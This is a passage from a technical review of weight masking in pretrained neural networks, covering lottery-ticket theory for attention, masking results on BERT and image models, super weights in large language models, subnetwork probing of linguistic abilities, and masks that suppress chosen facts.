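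The best CIFAR-10 masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights stay on. With random weights, a mask that keeps nearly everything leaves a nearly random network. BERT's weights, by contrast, are useful before any masking, so good masks can keep nearly all of them.

### Attention already has the extra layer

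The early theorems did not cover attention. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended them to attention.

Otsuka and colleagues note that masking one random matrix can't generally approximate an arbitrary matrix. Attention, however, always uses its matrices in pairs. If x and y are the vectors of two tokens, the score between them is proportional to

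xᵀ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) y

The query and key weights affect the attention score only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Each entry of this product is a sum of terms, each a query weight times a key weight. Masking can keep some of these terms and remove others, just as it can with routes through a hidden layer. The value and output matrices form a second such pair, so attention doesn't need twice the depth.

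Attention uses several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. For a fixed error, the theorem requires each random head to have a width proportional to d log(Hd^(3/2)), where H is the number of heads and d is the length of the token vectors. In a small synthetic test, the error fell roughly as 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the head's width, so every 12 extra dimensions roughly halved it. Longer texts did not make the error grow without limit.

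Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, so it does not cover BERT. They also trained masks on GPT-2 language models with random weights. Their proof uses larger query and key weights than usual, and in the experiments, enlarging these weights by a factor of about 2.8 gave the lowest loss. The masked models came closer to trained ones but did not match them.

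Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, had already masked transformers with random weights for translation. They reused one layer's weights throughout the network and gave each layer a different mask. On the IWSLT14 and WMT14 benchmarks, the masked network scored 29.45 and 17.29 in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Adding a frozen, pretrained embedding table raised the scores to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what trained transformers achieved.

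This success seems to conflict with the shuffled-weights control on BERT, where masking did no better than a trained head alone. The amount of data may explain the difference, because a mask over random weights has to learn everything from its training data, and MRPC is far smaller than translation datasets.

### What this implies for a model of fixed width

In the theorems, the random network can be as wide as the proof requires, but a pretrained model has a fixed width. A counting argument shows that this difference matters.

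A network with N weights has at most 2ᴺ masked versions. Pensia and colleagues proved that a network needs at least on the order of d² log(1/ε) weights for its masked versions to approximate every d-by-d linear layer of bounded norm to within ε. Their proof allows any distribution of weights, so the limit also applies to pretrained weights. As a rough guide, choosing among 100 possible values for a target weight takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), but a mask has only one bit per weight. Masking BERT therefore can't approximate every network of BERT's size, while full fine-tuning could in principle reach any of them.

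BERT-base's attention heads are also far narrower than the theorem requires. Each head is 64 numbers wide, while the required width is 768, the length of the token vectors, multiplied by a constant and a logarithm. The theorem therefore can't explain why masking BERT works, though it doesn't imply that masking must fail, because it shows only that the larger width is sufficient.

Each entry of a head's product W_Q W_Kᵀ is a sum of 64 terms, so a mask could reverse the sign of many entries, or enlarge them, by removing some of their terms. But it can't adjust the entries independently, because the product has 589,824 of them and the head's query and key matrices have only 98,304 weights between them. Deleting one query weight changes a whole row of the product.

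Fitting one task requires much less than being able to imitate every network. MRPC has about 3,700 yes-or-no training labels, which could form 2^3,700 patterns, while BERT's blocks have about 2^85,000,000 masks. That is easily enough masks for one of them to fit the task, though it doesn't guarantee that one does, because many masks must give nearly the same answers. Since pretraining has already produced useful features, a good mask may need to change very little.

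Training may not find that mask. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset. They derive this from the known difficulty of learning the weights of a small ReLU network, so the same limit applies to ordinary training in the worst case. The result is therefore no reason to prefer either masking or ordinary training on real data.

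Christopherson and colleagues consider it settled that good masks exist and see finding them as the main difficulty. In their tests on clothing photographs, random masks with 90% zeros were right 8.9% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while trained masks were right 77.7% of the time. With 95% zeros, the trained masks' accuracy fell to 60.6%. Training can thus find good masks even when they are rare. Their method can represent every mask, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the right one.

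What a mask can achieve also depends on whether it removes individual weights or whole neurons. Malach and colleagues proved that, in a random network with one hidden layer, removing whole neurons is only as powerful as training the output layer and leaving the rest random. Neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron, but masking individual weights can. Pretrained neurons are much better than random ones, so masking whole neurons may work better in a pretrained network than this theorem suggests.

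### Paintings, sketches and other unfamiliar images

If a mask relies on what pretraining put into the weights, it should do worse on tasks unlike the pretraining data. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Mallya and colleagues, who adapted networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs to recognise flowers, birds and cars, and to identify the subjects of hand-drawn sketches and the artists behind paintings. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50.

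| Task | Training images | Head only | Mask | Fine-tuned | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,040 | 14.0% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Birds | 5,994 | 30.0% | 18.4% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 47.2% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Sketches | 16,000 | 49.1% | 20.1% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Paintings | 42,129 | 44.4% | 28.7% | 24.4% | 30.5% |

Distance from the pretraining data doesn't predict on its own how far masking falls behind fine-tuning. Paintings and sketches both look very different from photographs, but masking's error rate is 4.3 percentage points higher than fine-tuning's on paintings, the largest gap, and only 0.9 points higher on sketches, the smallest. On VGG-16, an older network without normalisation layers, masking matched fine-tuning on paintings (29.9% against 29.8%) and made fewer errors on sketches (22.7% against 23.5%).

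Much of the gap between masking and fine-tuning on paintings came from ResNet-50's batch normalisation parameters, which the mask left unchanged. These parameters rescale and shift the values passing through the network. Deleting weights changes the typical size of those values, and Mallya and colleagues suspected that the old scaling no longer fitted. When they let these few parameters take new values by training them along with the mask, the error on paintings fell from 28.7% to 25.9%, closing almost two thirds of the gap. In DenseNet-121, the same change reduced the error from 29.6% to 25.9%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning.

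The share of zeros in the table rises in exactly the same order as the number of training images. Larger datasets got more training steps, because the main comparison used 30 passes through each dataset, and this may be the reason, as with the BERT masks for MRPC and MNLI. Mallya and colleagues instead read the share of zeros as a measure of how much the network had to change for each task, and noted that it seemed to rise with the head-only error. That fits the table less well, since cars have a higher head-only error than paintings but only half as many zeros. The higher share of zeros for paintings is therefore weak evidence that paintings are far from photographs.

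Changing the pretraining data while keeping the task the same tests the effect of distance more cleanly. Mallya and colleagues trained masks over three versions of ResNet-50. One was pretrained on ImageNet, which has many kinds of animals, plants and objects, and another on Places365, a larger collection of scenes such as beaches and bedrooms. The third had random weights.

| Task | Error from ImageNet weights | From Places365 weights | From random weights |
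|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.4% | 28.5% | 66.2% |
| Flowers | 5.2% | 10.9% | 71.2% |
| Cars | 10.4% | 13.7% | 77.8% |
| Sketches | 20.1% | 23.2% | 43.8% |
| Paintings | 28.7% | 31.2% | 64.7% |

Pretraining on scenes (Places365) instead of ImageNet raised the error most on birds, by 10 points, and roughly doubled it on flowers. A mask over ImageNet weights classified scenes as well as a network trained on scenes, with errors of 45.2% and 45.4%. But a mask over Places365 weights had an error of 32.6% on ImageNet, compared with 23.8% for the network trained on ImageNet. Mallya and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's greater variety. However, the experiment didn't include fine-tuned models that started from Places365, so it can't show whether a poor starting point hurts masking more than it hurts fine-tuning.

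Masking random weights gave a surprisingly low 43.8% error on sketches, compared with 49.1% from training a new head on an unmasked ImageNet network. Choosing which random weights to keep worked better here than keeping good photographic features fixed.

Written characters are also very different from photographs. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, masking was right 87.6% of the time, fine-tuning 87.7%, and a network trained from scratch 88.7%. On house-number digits, the three scored 97.2%, 96.6% and 96.6%. The comparison figures come from another team whose pretrained network was slightly different, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better. Frozen features with a new head reached only 58.8% on the characters and 43.5% on the digits, so the masks must have changed the features substantially.

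Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, also moved image networks between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But they used masks only to choose which weights in the last layer to freeze before fine-tuning the others. This reduced forgetting of the first domain but also lowered accuracy on the second. Because the method includes fine-tuning, the results don't measure what deletion alone can do.

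### Can a mask add new knowledge?

Evidence on this is thin for pretrained language models. Both Zhao et al. and Radiya-Dixit and Wang tested classification and tagging in English, the language BERT was pretrained on, so their results can't show whether a mask could teach BERT another language or a fact missing from its pretraining text. Masking's success on unfamiliar images is only indirect evidence, because sketches and photographs share edges and shapes, while the pretrained weights may contain nothing comparable for a new fact.

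Experiments on random weights show that masking can add knowledge to a model, although people often describe it as a way of revealing knowledge the model already contains. Zhang and colleagues, for example, present their masks for vision-language models as drawing out existing knowledge without adding any. But random weights contain no information about ImageNet's classes or about translation, so all the information the masked networks had about these tasks came from the training data and was stored in the choice of weights, apart from the embeddings that Shen and colleagues added in their best runs.

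A mask can therefore store new information in principle. In a pretrained model, it would have to do this with one bit per weight while preserving the weights that the rest of the model depends on. A direct test would be to train a mask on invented facts and then question the model about them in new wording. The test would also need a comparison with LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same facts, and a check of what the model had forgotten.

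### Some weights matter far more than others

Every move between neighbouring corners of the box switches one weight on or off, but the effect on the model can vary enormously. Earlier researchers found that some large language models have "super weights", a handful of individual weights whose removal ruins the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*.

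They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before / after | ARC-Easy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 / 47,951 | 60.6% / 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 / 42,024 | 73.3% / 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 / 3,543 | 81.9% / 34.3% |
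| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 / infinite | 80.3% / 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 / infinite | 80.8% / 25.1% |

Removing one weight out of about 7 billion lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy to chance. Weights like this one are in the feed-forward matrix that corresponds to W_O in BERT, and they produce unusually large values inside the network. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest of these values for all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so the pattern does not depend on a particular input.

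Removing two weights from each of five other models had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every language model has this weakness. But they chose the weights differently in the two groups of models, which weakens the evidence. In the first five models, they used positions that earlier work had found by tracing the spikes. In the other five, they removed the largest weights. One of the unaffected models was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed. The unaffected models may well have super weights that a search by size misses. The result does show that a large weight isn't necessarily important.

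The most important weights are not necessarily the best ones to change. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest by size, the accuracy of both OLMo models fell to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, excluding the super weights, raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once.

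Super weights make random starting masks risky. In their main experiments on BERT, Zhao and colleagues started with 5% of mask entries at zero. A random mask like that would delete Mistral-7B's super weight one time in twenty, and at least one of Llama-3-8B's three super weights about 14% of the time. Training might later restore a deleted weight, but until then the gradients would come from a broken model. Starting with every weight on avoids the problem at the first step, but if masks are sampled, any draw can still delete a super weight. If every score starts at 5, about one draw in 150 would remove Mistral-7B's.

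## Which linguistic abilities of BERT can a mask isolate?

Masks can find subnetworks of BERT that label parts of speech, grammatical relations and names well. This is strong evidence that the pretrained weights contain information about grammar and names. It is much weaker evidence that each ability has its own part of the model, because the experiments that found these subnetworks did not test BERT with them removed. When smaller networks were tested this way, some abilities were partly separable and others depended on many of the same weights.

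### Why probes can mislead

BERT's pretraining never requires it to name the subject of a sentence or label a word as a verb. To find out whether it has learned such things anyway, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes BERT's frozen vectors as input and predicts a linguistic property. If the probe is accurate, the vectors probably contain information about that property.

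The weakness of this method is that the probe also learns. If BERT's vector for each word recorded only which word it was, a large probe could still learn from labelled sentences that "river" is a noun and "sing" is a verb. It would then label most words correctly, even though the vectors encoded nothing about grammar. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, can learn less, but it misses any property that BERT encodes in a more complicated way.

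Cao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with subnetwork probing. They freeze BERT and train a hard concrete mask, which deletes parts of the model to find a subnetwork that performs the task. They add no new layers apart from the task head. If a mask can't learn much by itself, a high score should mean that BERT already contained most of what the task needs.

The experiments used BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and dependency parsing. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "the dog barked", it links "dog" to "barked" as its subject. Each task had between 12,500 and 14,000 training sentences.

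In the main experiments, each mask entry switched 768 weights on or off together, roughly one entry per neuron, so a mask had at most about 111,000 binary entries. The neural probe used for comparison was a hidden layer of 768 units between BERT's final vectors and the head, with about 1.2 million trained parameters.

Cao and colleagues also ran every method on two reset models. One has random weights in all 12 blocks but keeps BERT's pretrained embedding table, and the other has random weights in both the blocks and the embedding table. Scores are accuracy for parts of speech, the share of words with the correct link and relation for parsing, and F1 for names.

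| Task and method | Pretrained BERT | Blocks reset | Blocks and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech: neural probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parts of speech: full fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing: mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing: neural probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing: full fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
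| Names: mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names: neural probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Names: full fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

On pretrained BERT, the mask scored about 3 points higher than the neural probe on part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, and 10 points higher on parsing. It scored 2 to 6 points lower than full fine-tuning.

The mask probably outperforms the neural probe partly because it can act on every block, while the probe receives only the final vectors. If BERT computes a grammatical relation in its middle blocks and later blocks overwrite it, the probe can't recover it, but a mask can delete the weights that overwrite it. Cao and colleagues count this access to the whole model as a strength. However, a mask also changes what BERT computes, so a high score doesn't show that the unmasked model performs the task internally.

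### Does the mask learn the task itself?

A good probe should score poorly on the reset models, since their random blocks contain no learned grammar. Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask scores much lower than the neural probe on these models for parsing and named-entity recognition. Their table clearly supports this only for named-entity recognition with both blocks and embeddings reset, where the mask scored 30.83 and the neural probe 53.25.

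In the other comparisons on parsing and names, the mask scored between 3 points below the neural probe and slightly above it. On parts of speech, it beat the neural probe on both reset models, by 1.0 and 2.4 points. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so differences this small may be noise. The mask is clearly better at finding what BERT learned in pretraining, but the results give little evidence that it is worse at learning a task from scratch.

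The drop in score from pretrained BERT to a reset model is more informative than either score alone. When the blocks were reset, the mask's score fell by 33 points on parsing, 20 on names and only 6 on parts of speech. Most of the part-of-speech score therefore doesn't depend on pretrained blocks. Cao and colleagues expected this, because the pretrained embeddings still describe individual words, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Parsing depends on how words relate to one another, which the embeddings don't contain, so the parsing result is much better evidence than the part-of-speech result that pretraining taught BERT's blocks some grammar.

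All the methods also train a head, which can itself learn from labelled sentences. The parsing head compares pairs of words, so it may account for much of the 54 points on the model with random blocks. Cao and colleagues do not report results for a head alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the mask or the neural probe added.

These controls also apply only to masks over groups of weights. In random networks, masks over single weights can do far more than masks over whole neurons, so they might also learn much more from a reset BERT. They are also better at adapting the pretrained model. On the same collection of news sentences, Zhao and colleagues masked single weights and came within 0.1 points of fine-tuning at recognising names, while the coarser masks of Cao and colleagues fell almost 6 points short. Masks over single weights are therefore a better substitute for fine-tuning, but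 they are less reliable as probes because it is harder to rule out that they learned the task.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. At the strongest penalty for keeping weights, masked pretrained BERT was worse at recognising names than the masked model with random blocks, which had an F1 of 57.6. BERT's pretrained weights did hold information about names, but the mask had removed too many of those weights.

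### How much can 72 bits specify?

Cao and colleagues also varied how many weights each mask entry covered. At the coarsest setting, one entry switched a whole weight matrix on or off. BERT-base has six matrices in each of its 12 blocks, so this mask had 72 binary entries. The masked model still scored high on part-of-speech tagging and parsing.

A 72-bit mask holds far too little information to describe English grammar, so the knowledge must come from BERT's weights or from the trained head. The head is an unlikely source for parsing, because the reset models scored only 54 even with a much more detailed mask over their random blocks. Together, these results are the strongest evidence in the paper that BERT's pretrained blocks already contain much of what parsing requires.

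The comparison with the neural probe at small sizes is less convincing. Cao and colleagues shrank that probe by forcing BERT's 768 numbers per word through a narrower layer, and its accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. At one bit per trained number, that is a layer about 13 numbers wide, and the head receives only what passes through it. With the 72-bit mask, the head still receives all 768 numbers. The neural probe may therefore have failed because it discarded information, and a head with no probe might have done better.

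### Where the subnetworks lie

To see which blocks each task needs, Cao and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept performance within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the attention weights that remained in each block. The subnetwork for part-of-speech tagging was lowest in the model, the one for parsing was higher, and the one for recognizing names was higher still. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers on BERT's separate layers. In the model with random blocks, the remaining weights were spread evenly, so the order comes from pretraining, not the search method.

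This order doesn't imply that each task has its own region. Every block adds its result to the vector it receives, so if a mask deletes most of a block, the vector passes through with little change. A mask that clears the upper blocks in effect makes the model stop early. The part-of-speech mask may have kept the blocks that compute a word's part of speech and removed later ones that would have obscured it. The parsing subnetwork could use many of the same lower weights, but Cao and colleagues did not measure how many the subnetworks shared.

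### Do two searches find the same weights?

Zhao and colleagues report that BERT masks trained for the same task from different random seeds differ but perform similarly. This is evidence against an ability having its own part of the model, because repeated searches for that part should find much the same weights.

Some of that disagreement probably involves unimportant weights. Each seed puts the mask's initial zeros in different places, and training may not change the entry for a weight that hardly affects the task. Even so, no single mask can show which weights a task needs.

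To compare tasks, Zhao and colleagues used the same seed for both, so that both masks started out identical. They then calculated

s = (entries that differ between the trained masks) / (entries changed for task 1 + entries changed for task 2)

The dissimilarity s is 0 if training made the same changes for both tasks and 1 if it made no changes in common. For example, if training changes 1,000 entries for each task and 200 of those changes are the same, the trained masks differ in 1,600 entries and s is 0.8. Masks for different tasks tended to be dissimilar, even when the tasks were alike, and more so in the last block than in an early one.

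Radiya-Dixit and Wang compared which weights their masks removed for different GLUE tasks. In the value matrix of BERT's first block, the removed weights overlapped between tasks little more than they would by chance. They conclude that each mask is unique to its task.

That conclusion requires comparing two masks for the same task, which they did not do. If two MRPC masks also overlap little more than expected by chance, the low overlap between the MRPC and RTE masks is not evidence that the tasks use different weights. Many of the zeros in both masks could come from random sampling, and this noise alone would produce much of the pattern.

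The subnetworks also overlap almost completely. The MRPC mask keeps 98.7% of the weights and the RTE mask keeps 99.0%, so they share at least 97.7%. The masks differ only in which weights they remove, and neither isolates a small part of BERT that performs the task.

### Specialised subnetworks can still share weights

In other networks, separate searches for a mask can find mostly the same weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks, froze them, and learned a mask for one part of each network's task, with a penalty for every weight kept. In a small image network, two masks trained to recognise the same pair of classes shared 93% of the weights that either one kept.

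They point out that masks would overlap less in a network with several ways of doing the same job. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, encourages such redundancy. BERT uses dropout, which may be one reason its masks vary more between seeds.

Csordás and colleagues also tested what happens when a subnetwork is removed. They trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. They learned one mask for each operation, then inverted it to delete only the weights it had kept. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a feed-forward network and for an LSTM, which processes its input in steps.

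| Weights left in the network | Feed-forward: adding / multiplying | LSTM: adding / multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Only the addition subnetwork | 100 / 0 | 100 / 3 |
| All except the addition subnetwork | 13 / 69 | 2 / 6 |
| Only the multiplication subnetwork | 1 / 100 | 2 / 100 |
| All except the multiplication subnetwork | 20 / 17 | 1 / 2 |

Each subnetwork performed its own operation perfectly but could hardly do the other. Given a multiplication problem, the feed-forward network with the addition mask tended to add the numbers instead. From these results alone, one might conclude that the two operations were separate.

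Removing the subnetworks showed that addition and multiplication were not separate. Without the multiplication weights, both networks lost most of their ability to add. Only the feed-forward network could still multiply fairly well without its addition weights, at 69%. The two operations shared many weights, especially in the input and output layers, and the multiplication subnetwork was 3.8 times as large as the addition one. BERT's linguistic abilities may also be less separate than they look, because the BERT results include only the kind of evidence that made addition and multiplication look separate.

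In another experiment, the networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers. They learned addition twice instead of using the same weights for both sums. Removing the weights for the first pair from the LSTM cut its accuracy on that pair to 2% and left it at 100% on the second. To check that their method could detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues edited a feed-forward network so that its hidden layers couldn't distinguish the pairs. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs enter and outputs leave the network than on how similar two functions are. Two tasks could therefore use different weights in BERT even if they need the same grammatical knowledge.

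The effects of removing a subnetwork can be hard to interpret, because an ability can survive the removal of a subnetwork that performs it. When Csordás and colleagues deleted a pair's subnetwork only from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers intact, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose weights they had deleted. The network seemed to contain several ways to compute the same sum.

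### The mask depends on the examples

A mask keeps the weights needed for its training examples, which may cover less than the ability a researcher wants to isolate. Csordás and colleagues showed this with SCAN, a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must turn into a sequence of moves. They trained an LSTM and a small transformer on all kinds of commands, so both could handle the full task. They then trained masks on a set of commands that never combined "jump" with other words.

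The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", which suggests that they had not used one general rule for "twice". The mask would have kept the weights for such a rule, because other commands such as "walk twice" still relied on it. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights that led to the "jump" move. A transformer trained on mathematics problems of all difficulties also did much worse on hard problems when it received a mask trained only on easy ones, although the hard problems followed the same rules.

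The mask that Cao and colleagues trained to recognise names may have a similar limit. Its score shows that the subnetwork works on their news text, but the mask could have removed weights that BERT needs to recognise names in letters or novels.

A shortcut can also go unnoticed when the examples are narrow. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used subnetwork probing to study why transformers often fail on new combinations of familiar grammar. They trained a small transformer from scratch because pretraining would already have exposed the model to the constructions they wanted to keep new.

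During training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they described subjects or indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The model had to translate each sentence into Japanese or turn it into a logical formula. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right.

| New position of the phrase | Translation: whole model / subnetwork | Logical formulas: whole model / subnetwork |
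|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 47.0 / 91.4 | 55.3 / 91.2 |
| Subject | 0.0 / 57.0 | 0.1 / 12.4 |

Kumon and Yanaka infer that the trained model already contained a solution for indirect objects that its other weights obscured. However, they trained the mask on some of the sentences with the new construction. The mask also had a separate entry for every weight and kept between 50% and 71% of the weights in each layer, which leaves a very large number of possible masks. It may therefore have learned part of the solution from its training sentences, and they did not test this by repeating the search on a random model.

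For subjects, the same procedure reached only 12.4% on logical formulas, although the mask had been trained on examples of the construction. This suggests that a mask cannot learn every construction it is trained on. The success with indirect objects therefore probably depended at least partly on what the model had learned before the mask was trained.

Kumon and Yanaka then examined how the subnetwork worked by erasing selected grammatical information from the model's vectors, so that no linear classifier could recover it. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries cut accuracy on indirect objects to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects lowered it much less, although a solution based on grammatical rules should have needed that information. They conclude that the subnetwork relied partly on something other than grammar. A subnetwork can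 therefore perform a linguistic task well without having the ability the task was meant to measure.

### Removing a subnetwork from a small BERT

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, ran the removal test on language tasks with BERT-Small, which has four blocks. They gave the model four sentences and trained it to pick the one that broke a rule. In one task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, while the fourth had a plural subject or a plural verb, so the model had to check the grammatical number of both words. Another task did the same for a noun and a later pronoun, such as "himself" or "themselves".

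After freezing the trained model, the researchers learned a mask for one of the two checks, such as whether the subject is singular. The mask started soft and became steadily closer to binary during training, with a small penalty to keep the subnetwork small. They then measured accuracy on examples that depended on each check. If the two checks are separate, the subnetwork should do better on examples for its own check, and the model without the subnetwork should do better on examples for the other.

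The subnetworks did better on their own examples for all four checks (subject, verb, noun and pronoun). When Lepori and colleagues removed the subnetworks, the expected difference in damage between the two checks was statistically significant for the subject, noun and pronoun but not for the verb, so the separation was not perfect.

These models had learned the tasks from scratch. When Lepori and colleagues started from pretrained weights, removing a subnetwork separated the checks more reliably. In one pretrained model, three searches for the subject check each found a subnetwork of only about 8,500 of 12.8 million weights. But two of the three pretrained models failed to learn the singular version of the pronoun task, with accuracies of about 64% and 66%.

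Training masks over a control BERT-Small with random weights also produced subnetworks that did better on their own examples, so this result alone is not evidence that a trained model contains a separate part. But when Lepori and colleagues removed these subnetworks, the rest of the random network often still did better on the examples where removal should have lowered performance. The effect of removal differed significantly between trained and random models in all four checks.

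This control somewhat favored the trained models. For each trained model and check, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings and kept the one for which removal best separated the two checks on validation data. They reused these settings on the random models instead of repeating the search, so some of the difference between trained and random models may come from this tuning.

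The tasks are also a weak test of syntax, because the subject was always the second word of the sentence. The model could check that word without identifying it as the subject. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were interested in how a network organises two checks, whatever those checks are. Their result shows that BERT-Small can keep two simple checks partly separate, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate part for finding subjects.

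They compared masks from different searches in only one model, an image network that checked whether one shape was inside another and how many shapes there were. Three masks for "inside" shared 96% to 99% of their weights in each layer, as a proportion of the weights that any of them kept. Masks for "number" shared only 13% to 52%, though three random masks of that size would share about 1%. Masks for the two different checks overlapped even less in every layer, at 3% to 32%. The GLUE masks were not compared in this way. The image network's results show that how consistent masks are across searches can vary greatly between two abilities in the same network.

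### Tests for a claim of isolation

A claim that a mask has isolated an ability should pass four tests. The mask search should fail on models whose weights have been reset, and it should give similar results with several seeds. Removing the weights it finds should damage the ability and leave unrelated abilities intact. The table shows which of these tests the main studies ran.

| Study | Model | Random weights | Several searches compared | Subnetwork removed | Other abilities measured after removal |
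|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | BERT-base | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT-base | No | Yes | No | No |
| Radiya-Dixit and Wang | BERT-base | One task, shuffled weights | Only between tasks | No | No |
| Csordás and colleagues | Small networks | No | One image network | Yes | The other operation |
| Lepori and colleagues | BERT-Small, image networks | Yes | One image network | Yes | The other check |
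| Kumon and Yanaka | Small transformer | No | No | No | No |

Reset models show how much a mask can learn from its own training examples. For a fair comparison, the reset model needs the same kind of mask and an equally thorough search for good settings. Csordás and colleagues suggest another check that doesn't need random weights. They applied a trained mask to only half of a network's layers. If the mask had created a new way to do the task, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, which suggests the masks had mostly preserved what the networks were already doing.

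Researchers can train masks with several seeds and compare the overlap between masks for the same task with the overlap between masks for different tasks, and both with the overlap expected by chance. The masks need to be sparse, because two masks that each keep 99% of a model's weights will always overlap almost completely. Low overlap between masks for the same task would mean that each subnetwork is one of several that work, though the model could still have the ability.

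Removal is harder to test in pretrained BERT than in the smaller networks, because BERT has no output for parts of speech or grammatical relations. Researchers could train a new head after the removal, but the head might relearn part of the task. They could instead have BERT fill in missing words, and check whether it still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject. Either way, they would need to compare the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same matrices. If the ability survives, BERT may have another way to do the task.

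Measuring unrelated abilities guards against mistaking general damage to the model for the loss of one ability. Removing a single weight can ruin some large language models, so a subnetwork that included such a weight would seem essential to every ability tested. The abilities compared should be largely independent. Parsing depends on identifying verbs, so removing a part-of-speech subnetwork could damage parsing for that reason alone. Recognising the sentiment of a film review would be a better comparison, because it should depend much less on labelling every word correctly.

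## Can a mask remove a fact, a bias or a shortcut and leave the rest intact?

A mask can make a language model much worse at stating chosen facts while barely changing its measured performance on other facts and ordinary text. The mask may not erase those facts, since fine-tuning can undo most of its effect. Masks can also make a model rely less on a shortcut, an unintended cue that happens to predict the right answer in the training data. But a mask trained against one shortcut may not reduce reliance on others.

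### A loss that rewards forgetting

Most of the masks discussed so far were trained to perform a task. Training a mask to remove something requires a loss that rewards failure on a few examples and unchanged behaviour on everything else. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, designed such a loss for GPT-2, a family of text-generating models. They masked the pretrained weights, so their results apply directly to what the model learned in pretraining.

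Each mask targeted a small group of related facts, such as "a chart is a map" and "a district is a region". The model saw each sentence without its last word and had to predict that word. The loss has four terms:

L = λ₁L_target + λ₂L_facts + λ₃L_text + λ₄L_removed

Three of them use the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next word, p_M those of the masked model, and U a distribution that gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. Then:

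L_target = KL(U ‖ p_M), averaged over the facts to remove

L_facts = KL(p ‖ p_M), averaged over other facts

L_text = KL(p ‖ p_M), averaged over Wikipedia text

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. L_target is then 2.08. It falls to zero when every word has a probability of 0.25, so training pushes the model towards a uniform distribution rather than a particular wrong answer. The other two divergences pull the masked model back towards the original.

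L_removed is the average probability that the mask removes a weight. Penalizing it discourages removing weights unless doing so helps suppress the target. Subnetwork probing instead penalizes keeping weights.

Bayazit and colleagues set λ₁ to 1.5 and λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, and raised λ₄ from 2 to 3 during the second half of training. Such weighted sums can be hard to train because the gradients for forgetting and for retaining often conflict, which makes training unstable and damages the model (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025, *OFMU*). In a small test on two groups of facts, the choice of λ mattered a great deal. Tripling the weight on suppression, with the others at 1, raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of 12,516, while tripling the weight on ordinary text raised it by only 17.

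### What fails without each term

Bayazit and colleagues also left out one term at a time on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. The table gives the average change in perplexity.

| Loss | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
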